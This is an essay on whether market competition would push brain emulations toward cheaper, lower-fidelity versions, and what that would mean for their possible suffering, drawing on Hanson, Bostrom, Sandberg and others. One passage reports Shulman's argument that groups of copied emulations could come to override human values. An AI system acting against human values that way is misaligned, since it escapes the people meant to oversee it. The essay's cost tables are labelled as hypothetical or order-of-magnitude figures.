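# Economic pressure toward cheaper, lower-fidelity digital minds and its effect on welfare

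## What a brain emulation is and what it means to run one cheaply

A brain emulation is software that models a particular brain's parts and connections closely enough to behave as that brain would. Writers also call it an upload or an em. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but economists, philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about the consequences of doing so. An emulation of a good accountant could do accounts. Its owner could copy it like any other file, and each copy would cost little beyond the computer it runs on.

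If an accountant's emulation does the job just as well with half the detail of her brain left out, a firm that leaves it out can spend less on computing and undercut a firm that keeps it. This competition might push emulations toward lower fidelity, meaning that they reproduce the states and processes of the original brain less closely. How strong the pressure would be and how much detail could be removed are economic and engineering questions. The welfare question is how removing detail to save money would affect the emulation's experiences, including bad ones, if it has any.

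### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes the method many people expect to come first, which destroys the original brain. Technicians freeze the brain and work through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that accurately represents how neurons behave, and run the model.

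Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how the brain as a whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in the technical roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that it mainly requires a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson compares this to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new version. Or she can write an emulator that makes the new machine respond to the program as the old one did, which doesn't require knowing how the program works.

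*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the original's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A simulation matches the outputs but doesn't necessarily reproduce what caused them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It writes in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

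The level of detail in an emulation determines its cost. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from modules that stand for whole mental functions, through networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside each cell, to quantum interactions between molecules. The computing power required rises rapidly at finer levels. Their programme relies on scale separation, the assumption that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, the finer detail underneath stops mattering to what happens above, much as the exact currents in a computer chip do not matter to the logic it performs. Emulation is feasible only if such a level exists, and a firm that models anything below that level is wasting money.

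Nobody yet knows where that level is. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a central and unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre.

### The "good enough" model

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) set a standard for how closely a model must match a brain. He imagines that researchers can identify small units in the brain, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and that they have a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes as it interacts with the others. If they connect the modelled units as the real ones are connected in a particular brain, the whole should show the same general outward behaviour as that brain, though it will not reproduce every detail. Hanson thinks such a model must exist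 partly because brain states are stable under small disturbances, and so should also be stable under small errors in the model.

The writer Tim Lee objected that small errors would grow as they do in a long-range weather forecast, because nobody designed the brain to a specification and a modeller has to guess what to leave out. Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that brains differ from weather because they process signals. He argued that a signal processor works only if its signals are largely independent of the rest of its physics, and that natural selection has had millions of years to favour brains with that property. He pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, and to people on moderate doses of drugs who can still do most of what most jobs require. He wrote that the equivalent of brains on mild drugs would be plenty to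 replace human workers.

This is plausible as a claim about work, but in both of Hanson's examples the experience changes even though the practical function survives. He grants that someone with one artificial ear and one natural ear could probably tell them apart, and many people take drugs because drugs change how they feel. "Good enough" is a standard for behaviour, and Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an upload felt the same, or felt anything at all.

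Hanson placed "proto-uploads" below this standard. These are brain models that get important details wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotions, and he expected most of them to go mad or attempt suicide. An emulation's minimum useful fidelity is the lowest fidelity at which it still does a given job well enough to be worth running. This presumably varies by job, since a night watchman's emulation and a negotiator's would need different abilities.

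### Five ways to pay less

Suppose a firm runs an emulation of a clerk who processes insurance claims, and wants a smaller bill.

It can run the emulation slower. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy of emulated workers, Hanson (2016) estimates that running cost is roughly proportional to speed, probably for speeds up to at least a million times faster or slower than human speed. At a tenth of the speed, the clerk's emulation costs about a tenth as much per day but also processes a tenth as many claims, so the cost per claim barely changes. Slowing down is mainly useful when the work can wait, or when an owner wants to keep a retired emulation running for very little money.

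The firm can also run a copy briefly and delete it. Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy made at the start of a workday and ended or retired by its close. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody pays to run them through evenings and sleep. But the firm loses whatever the copy learned from the task.

Neither method changes the model. A slow copy and a short-lived copy go through the same kinds of states as the full-price version, but more slowly or for less time. Both methods raise their own moral questions, especially about death, though only the other three lower fidelity.

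One way to make an emulation cheaper to run is to remove parts, such as circuits for smell that an emulated claims clerk never uses. Hanson wrote in 1994 of splitting off "partials" of minds, but he expected this only after people had learned much more about the brain's high-level organisation, and in 2016 he still allowed for only a limited set of useful tweaks. Removing parts is difficult because it requires understanding the brain well enough to know which ones are safe to remove, and people can build an emulation without that understanding.

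Another way to reduce the computation is to keep every region but represent it in less detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a simple rule for a synapse's effect on signals might replace the detailed chemistry underneath. An emulation that leaves out or merges details is a simplified model, and it runs a different and smaller computation than a full emulation. This kind of simplification could happen even without a ruthless employer. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may include more detail than later ones, because at first nobody will have enough experience to know which details are unnecessary.

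The closest thing to a real case is a simulation that was both slowed down and simplified. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. The researchers estimated its wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The estimated wiring and missing synapses reduced the model's fidelity, but the slow speed did not.

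The last method is to leave the program unchanged and run it on unreliable hardware, whose components follow their rules only with some probability. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006) gives the example of a logic gate that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and that follows this rule with 95 per cent probability each time. A computer full of such gates will usually depart from the intended computation and return wrong answers, which the firm will notice. But the firm has no reason to notice errors if they are rare enough that the claims still come out right, or if they happen not to affect the results.

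### The assumption that a computation can be conscious

All of this matters to the emulation only if it has experiences. Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently powerful digital computer running a suitable and very complex program would have them. The computer has to implement the computation, which means that its physical states and causal dispositions match the steps of the program, so a printout of the program doesn't qualify.

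Biological theorists of consciousness reject the assumption. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises John Searle's view that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, as digestion is of the stomach, and that a computer model of the stomach's chemistry does not digest food. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), the biological view has recently gained support, and its adherents conclude that approaches based on computer chips will never produce consciousness.

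*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) concedes that a simulated hurricane does not make the computer windy. Whether a simulated brain similarly lacks consciousness depends on what consciousness is. If it consists in some chemical or electromagnetic process, a digital copy may well lack it. If it consists in causal organisation, as functionalists hold, calling the copy a simulation does not show that it lacks consciousness. Chalmers contrasts a simulated rainstorm, which is not wet, with a simulated computer, which is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like the computer in this respect, in part because nobody can explain how neurons produce experience either, so the lack of an explanation for silicon is no reason to favour neurons. His argument is a reason to take seriously the assumption that a simulated brain could be conscious, but it falls well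 short of proof.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* describes an intermediate view, held by Milinkovic and Aru, that consciousness may need a biological style of computation, whatever material it runs on. One feature of that style is that its levels of organisation cannot be separated. This would make it hard to simplify an emulation while keeping it conscious, because engineers rely on separable levels to discard detail.

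If strict biological theories of consciousness are right, no emulation on a digital computer suffers at any fidelity, and running one more cheaply does it no harm. Claims about the welfare of emulations therefore depend on the assumption that a suitable computation can be conscious.

### What could happen to a clerk's distress

We grant the assumption and suppose that the insurance clerk's emulation is in distress. At full fidelity, it complains. The firm then cuts fidelity to the lowest level at which it still processes claims correctly, and the complaints may or may not stop. Four things could have happened to the distress.

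The cut may have removed whatever turned the feeling into complaints or slower work, but left the feeling itself. This would be hidden suffering, meaning suffering that continues without the behaviour or reports that would reveal it. Emulations would be prone to it even without any cut. Hanson observed in 1994 that uploads might have more conscious control over their faces than humans do, and that somebody could torture one without leaving direct physical evidence.

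The least familiar of the four possibilities is that there is less distress, although it feels exactly as bad. Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and there would be no hedonistic objection to making the copy. So the quantity of experience can change without any change in how it feels. With whole, separate brains, it changes by whole numbers. Bostrom argues that on unreliable hardware it could also take fractional values, so one emulation might contain less than one clerk's worth of distress. Dilution is a fall in the quantity of experience per mind, with its felt quality unchanged.

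Quantity of experience differs from intensity, which is how strong an experience feels to its subject. A raging toothache is more intense than a mild one. Two people with identical mild toothaches have twice as much toothache between them as one person has, but neither feels anything extra. Bostrom considers calling his new dimension "intensity" but warns that the word would mislead, because a more intense pain is a different feeling. How to count experiences is still an open problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* includes the related question of whether pains of a fixed intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

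The distress may also feel different, including in its intensity. Lower fidelity might make it duller, but not necessarily, since Hanson expected missing details to drive his proto-uploads mad. A crude model of the clerk's brain might replace ordinary worry with confusion, or with a dread that the clerk had never felt.

Finally, the emulation may feel nothing as it processes claims and makes decisions. The complaints could even continue if the part of the model that produces them is still running.

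Some of these changes can happen together. Bostrom notes that when a person drifts into dreamless sleep, the quality of her experience certainly changes, and its quantity may change too. A cheaper emulated clerk could likewise have experience that is both duller and smaller in quantity.

### What the buyer can see

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two ways an emulation can succeed. One is to fill a social role, for example by performing all the tasks of a normally human job. The other is to have subjective states of the same kind as the original brain would have had. Only the second depends on the philosophical assumption that the same mental state can occur in different materials, and an employer needs only the first. In *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser asks Koene how much detail an emulation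 would need to fill a job, using that criterion to set questions of consciousness aside.

The insurance firm sees claims, error rates and a computing bill, and these are the same whichever of the four things has happened, because the firm cut fidelity only as far as the work allowed. Asking the emulation how it feels helps little, because the answer is another output of the same software. A hidden sufferer may report that all is well. A diluted clerk will report the same distress as an undiluted one, because it feels no difference. Hanson argued in 1994 that a model which acts like the original brain has to act as if it feels, so an emulation that feels nothing may still report distress. As Chalmers remarks, nobody has a "consciousness meter" that could settle the matter.

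An engineer who can inspect the model's internals could learn somewhat more than the buyer. She could check how often the hardware makes errors and whether the processes that accompanied the clerk's distress at full fidelity are still running. With a theory of consciousness to interpret the results, she might rule out some possibilities. But the inspection costs money and does not improve the clerk's work on claims. If competition has driven an emulation's pay down to a subsistence wage that just covers its hardware, energy and upkeep, it is hard to see who would pay for the inspection.

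## Economic models: when competition favours a cheaper mind

Hanson has argued since 1994 that most emulations would end up on a subsistence wage, or close to it. An emulation on such a wage has nothing left over for anything its work doesn't require. But concluding that low pay would lead to low fidelity requires a further argument, which Hanson mostly declines to make.

### How copying pushes down pay

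Hanson starts with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. An investor offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while the original keeps her possessions, spouse and job. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy will find its life worth living. That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, will cover some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, she can agree even if the copy starts life in debt for its new computer, because it can pay off the debt and still be glad to exist.

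The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every new lawyer adds to the competition, so wages fall until they reach the least that a copy would accept, and only then does the copying stop. Most emulated lawyers may refuse to be copied, but this does little to protect wages, because a few willing lawyers can supply as many copies as the market will take. Hanson assumes only that the willing lawyers are too numerous to band together and keep wages up. He expects wages to settle near the lowest that any capable lawyer would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of that lawyer. In trades where no emulation is trained, investors can lend a copy the money to train, so wages fall there too.

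How low wages fall depends on what stops the copying. Copying could stop above subsistence if no capable emulation thinks a copy is worth making at lower pay. Hanson accepts that this would happen if people kept their present values, since few productive people today would work for subsistence. But he thinks copying would change which values are common. Investors would look for the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values, who prize life even when it is hard, and whose copies would soon make up most of the population. Wages could then fall to subsistence, which Hanson defines as the point where any further cut in an emulation's standard of living would reduce its output, and so its wages, by so much that it could not afford even the lower standard.

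In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that by the time 1,000 humans have become emulations that compete for jobs, and engineers have 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. The extra pay that clever or attractive workers now earn would mostly vanish, because a firm can copy a brilliant emulation as easily as a dull one. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes that passage on Econlib, is scathing about much of the book but accepts this part. He considers Malthus's theory, in which population growth drives wages down to subsistence, a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it would hold for minds that can be copied like software.

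Hanson's factor of four implies that hardware and utilities make up at least a quarter of an emulation's wage. Unlike an employer of humans, a firm using emulations might reduce these costs by giving its workers smaller brains. If it halved these costs and competition made it pass on the saving, the cost of a worker would fall by between an eighth and a half.

Firms would have other savings to make first, such as using short-lived copies, which Hanson expects to cut costs by a factor of two or three. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon whose employer lets her have one good night's sleep and then saves a copy. The copy performs surgery until it tires, then the employer deletes it and uses a fresh copy of the rested surgeon for the next patient, so the employer pays for her sleep only once. He also describes an emulation that takes a holiday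 every day while a thousand copies of it work, each remembering a life of constant holidays. Once every firm uses such copies, though, they give no firm an advantage, and a firm that wants to undercut the rest has to save on something else.

### Where Hanson's argument stops

Hanson's *The Age of Em* has a section titled "Miserly Minds", but his summary of the chapter containing it discusses saving energy and time and doesn't mention leaving out any of the brain's detail. According to the summary, emulations on reversible hardware, which saves energy because it can run its steps backwards, would use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. They would spend about as much on renting the hardware as on powering and cooling it, and they could change speed temporarily.

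Some of his other predictions are closer to the subject. He expects emulation hardware to be fault-tolerant, meaning it keeps working when some of its parts fail. This might let firms buy cheaper, less reliable parts, but the system might equally catch every error before it affects the emulation. In 1994 he thought that early uploads could earn a living by writing novels or doing mathematics with very crude fingers, eyes and ears, which would save money on the body rather than the mind. He also predicted that competition would eliminate "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't contribute its share to long-term productivity. That prediction was about how emulations would spend their income, not about surplus brain detail.

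Hanson resists other people's proposals to cut something out of the mind itself. A reader named Tom West, commenting on a second Econlib post by Caplan, found it almost ridiculous that a civilisation could emulate brains but not know how to suppress self-awareness. He suggested that if emulations kept their intellect but lost their self-awareness, nobody would have to motivate or fear them. Hanson replied that we don't know of any "self-awareness" part that can be cut out while the rest goes on working. West agreed that this is true now, but said that researchers with emulations would have an infinite number of beings to experiment on. A contributor to *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a 2016 exchange on a futurists' mailing list, objected to comparing brains with compiled software that nobody dares to modify. He argued that brains are modular, and that by the time anyone can emulate one,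 whole sciences will have described it on many levels.

Hanson assumes that people will understand little of how the brain is organised. This is well founded for the first emulations, since on his account people can build them without that understanding. The assumption is harder to defend for the whole era of emulations. He expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar, but its researchers could think a thousand times faster than we do, which would give them a thousand years or more of thinking time to study the brain.

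Simplifying a brain's parts also requires less understanding than reorganising the brain. An engineer who wants to remove self-awareness has to know where it is. But to test whether a synapse needs all its chemistry, she can replace the chemistry with a simple rule in one copy, run that copy on last month's insurance claims, and check whether the answers are still right. If they are, she keeps the change and tries another. This takes patience and computing power but almost no theory. Hanson's reason for expecting few useful tweaks therefore gives us little reason to expect that fine detail will be kept.

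The argument that competition favours low-fidelity minds combines Hanson's account of wages with the premise that some of a brain's detail costs more to run than it contributes to the work. Competition would then lower fidelity for the same reason that it lowers the standard of living in Hanson's account. Fidelity would stop falling at a similar point, where any further cut would lose more in output than it saved.

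Someone also has to agree to the reduction in fidelity, or lack the power to refuse it. Hanson's contract lawyer decides whether her copy's life would be worth living, and she might well refuse to authorise a simplified copy. But if a few compliant lawyers are enough to lower everyone's wages, fidelity would also fall for everyone once a few lawyers accepted being simplified.

### An employer's choice

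In a footnote to his 1994 paper, Hanson specifies that he means wages "per product produced, not per time spent". An employer who thinks this way will choose the version of a mind that gives the most output per unit of cost. The table illustrates this choice with four versions of the insurance clerk. All its numbers are hypothetical, and none come from a published model or measurement.

| Version of the clerk | Output | Running cost | Output per unit of cost | Output per unit of cost, with an overhead of 50 per mind |
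|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Trimmed | 95 | 40 | 2.38 | 1.06 |
| Coarse | 60 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| Skeletal | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

If running cost is the only cost, the employer buys coarse clerks. Each does little more than half the work of a full clerk, but five of them cost the same as one full clerk and process three times as many claims. The skeletal clerk is cheaper still but a bad bargain, because saving the last 10 units removes nearly all its usefulness, so even an employer who cares only about money would stop cutting before that point.

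The last column adds an overhead of 50 for each mind, however detailed it is. This might cover a supervisor's time, a fee to the person whose brain the firm copied, or a place in a virtual office. Five coarse clerks now incur five overheads, so the trimmed clerk becomes the best buy. It overtakes the coarse clerks once the overhead passes about 14, but the full clerk doesn't become the best buy until the overhead passes 1,100, or eleven times the full clerk's own running cost.

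If wages lie within a factor of four of hardware cost, as in Hanson's figures, and the whole gap is overhead of this kind, a full clerk that costs 100 to run has an overhead of between 0 and 300. Over most of that range the employer prefers the trimmed clerk. It prefers the coarse one when overhead is near zero, and it never prefers the full one. This result depends mostly on the table's assumption that a firm can save 60 per cent of the cost of a brain and lose only 5 per cent of its output. Whether real simplifications can ever save that much with so little loss is an engineering question. If trimming reduced output by 70 units instead of 5, the full clerk would beat the trimmed one even without overhead.

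The table also leaves out the cost of developing the simplified version, which a firm pays once and can spread over every copy. If development costs a million units and saves 60 a year on each clerk, a firm with a million clerks recovers its money in about a week, while a firm with a thousand takes nearly seventeen years. Hanson distinguishes mass labour markets, where firms create workers together in large numbers, from niche markets that need only a few of each kind. Simplification should therefore reach the mass markets first, where most of the minds would be.

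All of this assumes that two workers who each do half as much are as good as one. That is roughly true of insurance claims, but not of a negotiation, where five mediocre negotiators can't replace a good one, or of a proof that none of the five can follow. An employer who needs a single mind with an output of at least 90 buys the trimmed clerk even with no overhead, and one who needs 98 has to buy the full version.

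Minds need to be even more reliable when they work in teams. Suppose the output figures are the percentage chance that a mind gets its part of a job right, and a job passes through ten minds, any of which can spoil it. Ten full minds cost 1,000 and never fail. Ten trimmed minds cost only 400, but they finish the job correctly about 60 per cent of the time, so each success costs the firm about 670. Ten coarse minds succeed about six times in a thousand, at a cost of about 33,000 per success. The coarse mind, which was the best buy when it worked alone, is now by far the most expensive per success. If the job passes through eighteen minds or more, the full version becomes the cheapest, because the trimmed minds' failures outweigh their lower cost. A firm could avoid much of this loss by checking the work at every stage, but it would have to pay for the checking.

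The minimum useful fidelity depends on the job, even for emulations of the same brain. A person's emulation might run in full detail on a surgical team but in much less detail in a claims department.

### Elite minds and obedient ones

Hanson's description of the workforce suggests that many jobs would be demanding. He expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive humans, people about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Since a skilled copy would cost no more than an unskilled one, he expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. If employers can run the best minds for the price of the hardware, they have less reason to accept poor ones.

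Copying exceptional people could protect fidelity. Olympic champions beat their rivals by small margins, and a firm that copies one for that margin will not want to lose it by modelling her brain roughly. But exceptional ability also gives an employer more room to cut. A brilliant accountant who loses a third of her ability may still be more than good enough for routine bookkeeping, while a barely competent one who loses a third is unemployable. So elite minds probably keep their detail in work where only the best performer is rewarded, and are particularly likely to lose it in work that only has to meet a fixed standard.

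Caplan has a different objection to Hanson's workforce. On Econlib, he asks why employers who can choose from all of humanity wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who serve without complaint. He thinks this undermines most of the book's detail, because Hanson keeps inferring emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary people. The criticism seems right to me about personality, but it has less bearing on the case for low fidelity.

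Selecting obedient people lowers the wage workers demand but not the hardware bill, since an obedient brain has as many synapses as a rebellious one. An employer with a perfectly docile workforce would therefore still save money by simplifying its workers' brains.

Caplan also disputes Hanson's claim that emulations would live fairly well. Hanson argues that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and that employers would rarely use pain to motivate them, because employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it now. Caplan replies that modern employers avoid it because their workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and the fear of execution motivated them powerfully. Hanson argues that wages near subsistence would leave little profit in owning a worker. That explains why nobody would bother to enslave an emulation, but an employer who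 already controls one could still threaten it. If threats work, employers would have a financial reason to preserve the capacity to suffer. Studies of people and animals bear on whether miserable workers are in fact more productive.

### Taking minds apart

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes an economy that buys parts of minds instead of whole ones. In his "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, scientists learn to isolate the modules of an uploaded mind and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. Uploads then see little reason to know arithmetic when they can rent a module to do their accounts. They go on to hire language modules to express their thoughts, and finally executive modules to manage their personal affairs. Some uploads prefer to do these things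 themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less competitive than the uploads that outsource.

Outsourcing removes minds in a different way from simplification. A simplified clerk still has a memory, a command of language and some ability to add, all connected as they were in the original brain but modelled in less detail. Outsourcing splits these abilities into separate modules, each with its own ten thousand customers. Each module may reproduce the brain tissue it came from in full detail, but no system connects the clerk's memory, worries and arithmetic any longer. If consciousness depends on that connection, outsourcing ends the clerk's mind even when no detail is lost.

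Bostrom's worst case is a society full of complex, intelligent structures in which nobody is conscious. To support the idea that modules don't matter morally, he observes that we don't think a neurosurgeon harms anyone by removing a piece of brain that contains an epileptic centre. This assumption about removed tissue is harder to apply to a language module that runs all day and is as complex as a large part of a brain. Such a module may have some experience of its own. Outsourcing might then leave many small, strange conscious subjects instead of none.

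Competition might also never split minds into separate modules. Bostrom concedes that the most efficient grouping of abilities may be about the size of a human mind, because a mathematics module may have to be tailored to the language module it works with, and both to the executive, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human-type minds may be the best design only for a brain made of neurons, which can't swap parts or send high-bandwidth signals to other brains. As background, he cites the economic literature on firms that began with Ronald Coase's 1937 paper. Coase asked why companies employ people when they could buy each service on the market, and answered that using the market has its own costs. By the same logic, minds would stay whole as long as it costs more to coordinate rented modules than to run a complete person.

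In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but their lives are hardly worth having. He argues that our taste for things we enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art and friendship, helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce but may not help a future worker. The most profitable activity might be endless, intense drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Alexander describes how a firm might bring this about with tweaks that Hanson's assumptions already allow. It could apply the equivalent of a stimulant drug to one region of an emulated brain, with no body to harm and a backup to reload if something went wrong, until the worker could no longer let her mind wander. It could also take control of her reward centre. None of this requires a smaller computation, so the firm would still be paying to run a whole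 mind, but one occupied almost entirely by the job.

Play might survive if it were useful as a signal. Peacocks keep their extravagant tails because only a fit bird can sustain one, and humans may dance and write poetry for related reasons. Bostrom doubts that signalling would preserve much play. Many such displays help attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. An upload could also prove its quality by hiring an auditor to inspect its mind directly, which would take fewer resources than learning and performing such displays.

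Bostrom argues against the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards better things. He doesn't claim that either scenario is likely, and he writes that we do not know whether a bad outcome is the default. He returned to both scenarios in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared the society without consciousness to a Disneyland without children. His argument is strongest as a warning about incentives, because neither scenario requires anyone to have a worse motive than saving money. The employer in the table bought the cheapest way to process claims and never decided to remove anybody's experience.

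### Taxes, subsidies and world government

Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it, because a ban would forbid it even where it is enormously productive. He pairs the tax with a subsidy for "eudaemonic" minds, his term for those that keep their consciousness and their interest in activities enjoyed for their own sake. Firms would then outsource only where the gains are greatest, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

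Bostrom thinks the market would fail to protect eudaemonic minds without help from the tax system, even if some people value them enough to pay for them. Owners whose property rights are imperfectly enforced may lose their resources to more productive and less scrupulous competitors, through open theft or lobbying. Values can also drift. If eudaemonic minds sometimes turn into non-eudaemonic ones, or create copies that do, their numbers will shrink unless as many convert in the opposite direction. Even if everyone wants eudaemonic minds to exist in the far future, people may fail to provide for them, because each person's contribution makes almost no difference and so each spends her money on something else.

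A similar tax could protect fidelity. In the table, with no overhead, a government that wanted employers to choose the full clerk would have to add more than 55 to the trimmed clerk's running cost of 40, and more than 40 to the coarse clerk's running cost of 20. It could instead pay just over two-thirds of the full clerk's running cost. Either policy would work inside the country, but processing a claim there would use three times as many resources as in a country that allowed coarse clerks. Bostrom sees this difficulty in any local rule. Selection would start again among countries, and those that maximised output would outgrow those that protected their minds. Governments that expected this might drop their protections before they had lost anything.

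Bostrom concludes that if such an outcome is the default, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance of leading powers. With no external competitors, it could survive without being as productive as possible. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but says that it would need strong surveillance and would be hard to manage.

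Hanson also discussed a tax, but for a different purpose. In 1994 he argued that people would do better to accept uploads. If voters forced politicians to act, he thought they should tax uploads and their copies instead of banning them, and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose out. He warned against especially heavy taxes, and noted that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

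To tax low fidelity, the authorities would also need to know which details matter to the mind. A tax on removing any detail would make firms waste large sums simulating chemistry that contributes nothing to anyone's experience. If the tax applied only to removals that change behaviour, it would miss the cuts firms most want to make, which are those that leave behaviour unchanged.

Cooperation might also come from the emulations themselves. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought that these groups could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but that their capacities and internal unity would also increase the risk of their overriding human values. They would also weaken one of the few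 limits on falling fidelity, which is that an emulation like Hanson's contract lawyer asks whether her copy's life will be worth living. A copy that accepts deletion for the good of its group might accept simplification just as readily. But if its group were the only one in the world, the group could equally decide that none of its members should have to be simplified.

### If other AI takes the jobs first

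The arguments above assume that someone will want to hire emulations. Hanson assumes that when emulations arrive, AI built in other ways will be less than halfway to human ability, so emulated labour will be in demand for a long time. When Gizmodo asked him why advanced algorithms wouldn't do the work, he answered that after centuries of automation we still pay far more to rent human workers than to rent machines. Alexander found the case for slow AI weak. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, and he concluded that the rest would take centuries, though he acknowledged surveys in which AI researchers predicted less than fifty years. Alexander added that engineers built cars without copying muscles and aeroplanes that don't flap, so copying the brain would be an unusual way to build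 a thinking machine.

Hanson's premise that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulated accountant is ready for work looks improbable on the evidence of 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The figure was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. These are mostly well-defined computer tasks, and many forecasters still expect full human ability to take decades: the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put it at 2050, assuming that it comes this century.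 But emulation has much further to go. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world who work on it, and Asimov Press calls a human-scale emulation within our lifetimes a "monumental task".

If other AI can do the accountant's job more cheaply, no employer will run her at any fidelity, so competition will not push employers toward a lower-fidelity version of her. Emulations might still find work where customers insist on a human mind, or where brains turn out to be unusually efficient. People might also pay to have themselves emulated to go on living. Such a customer is buying the experience itself, so she has reason to pay for detail that an employer would discard. But she would still have a budget, and she would know no better than the employer which details she could do without.

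## Engineering evidence: which details can be cut and what that saves

The trimmed clerk in the hypothetical table cost 60 per cent less to run than the full one and produced only 5 per cent less. Nobody can check those numbers, because no human emulation exists. But researchers have estimated what one would cost at different levels of detail, and have built simplified models of the brains of small animals.

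### The cost of each level

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a human emulation would need for most of their eleven levels. They multiplied the number of items the model tracks by the number of operations per item in each time step and by the number of time steps per second. The table gives their results for an emulation running at human speed. From level 4 on, each level also tracks everything in the level before it.

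| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole mental functions, as separate modules | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages inside each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
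| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Where in the cell those complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Positions of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and Sandberg and Bostrom call them debatable. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most of the experts thought an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9, but that mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5.

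A firm might therefore face a choice between level 5 and level 4. Suppose it owns a machine with exactly the processing power and memory for one clerk at level 5. The machine could still hold only one clerk at level 4, because each needs 8,000 terabytes of memory and the machine has 10,000. Its processing power would be enough for 10,000 level 4 clerks. (The table gives 10¹⁸ operations a second for level 4, but ten operations for each of 10¹⁵ connections, a thousand times a second, would come to 10¹⁹, which would reduce the number to 1,000.)

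The firm could use the spare processing power to run that one clerk up to 10,000 times faster, if the memory could supply data quickly enough. Or it could buy more memory and run 10,000 separate clerks, but they would need 80 million terabytes. Half of the storage at level 4 records which neurons connect to which. Copies of the same person whose wiring never changes could share one such record, which would cut the memory for each clerk by almost half.

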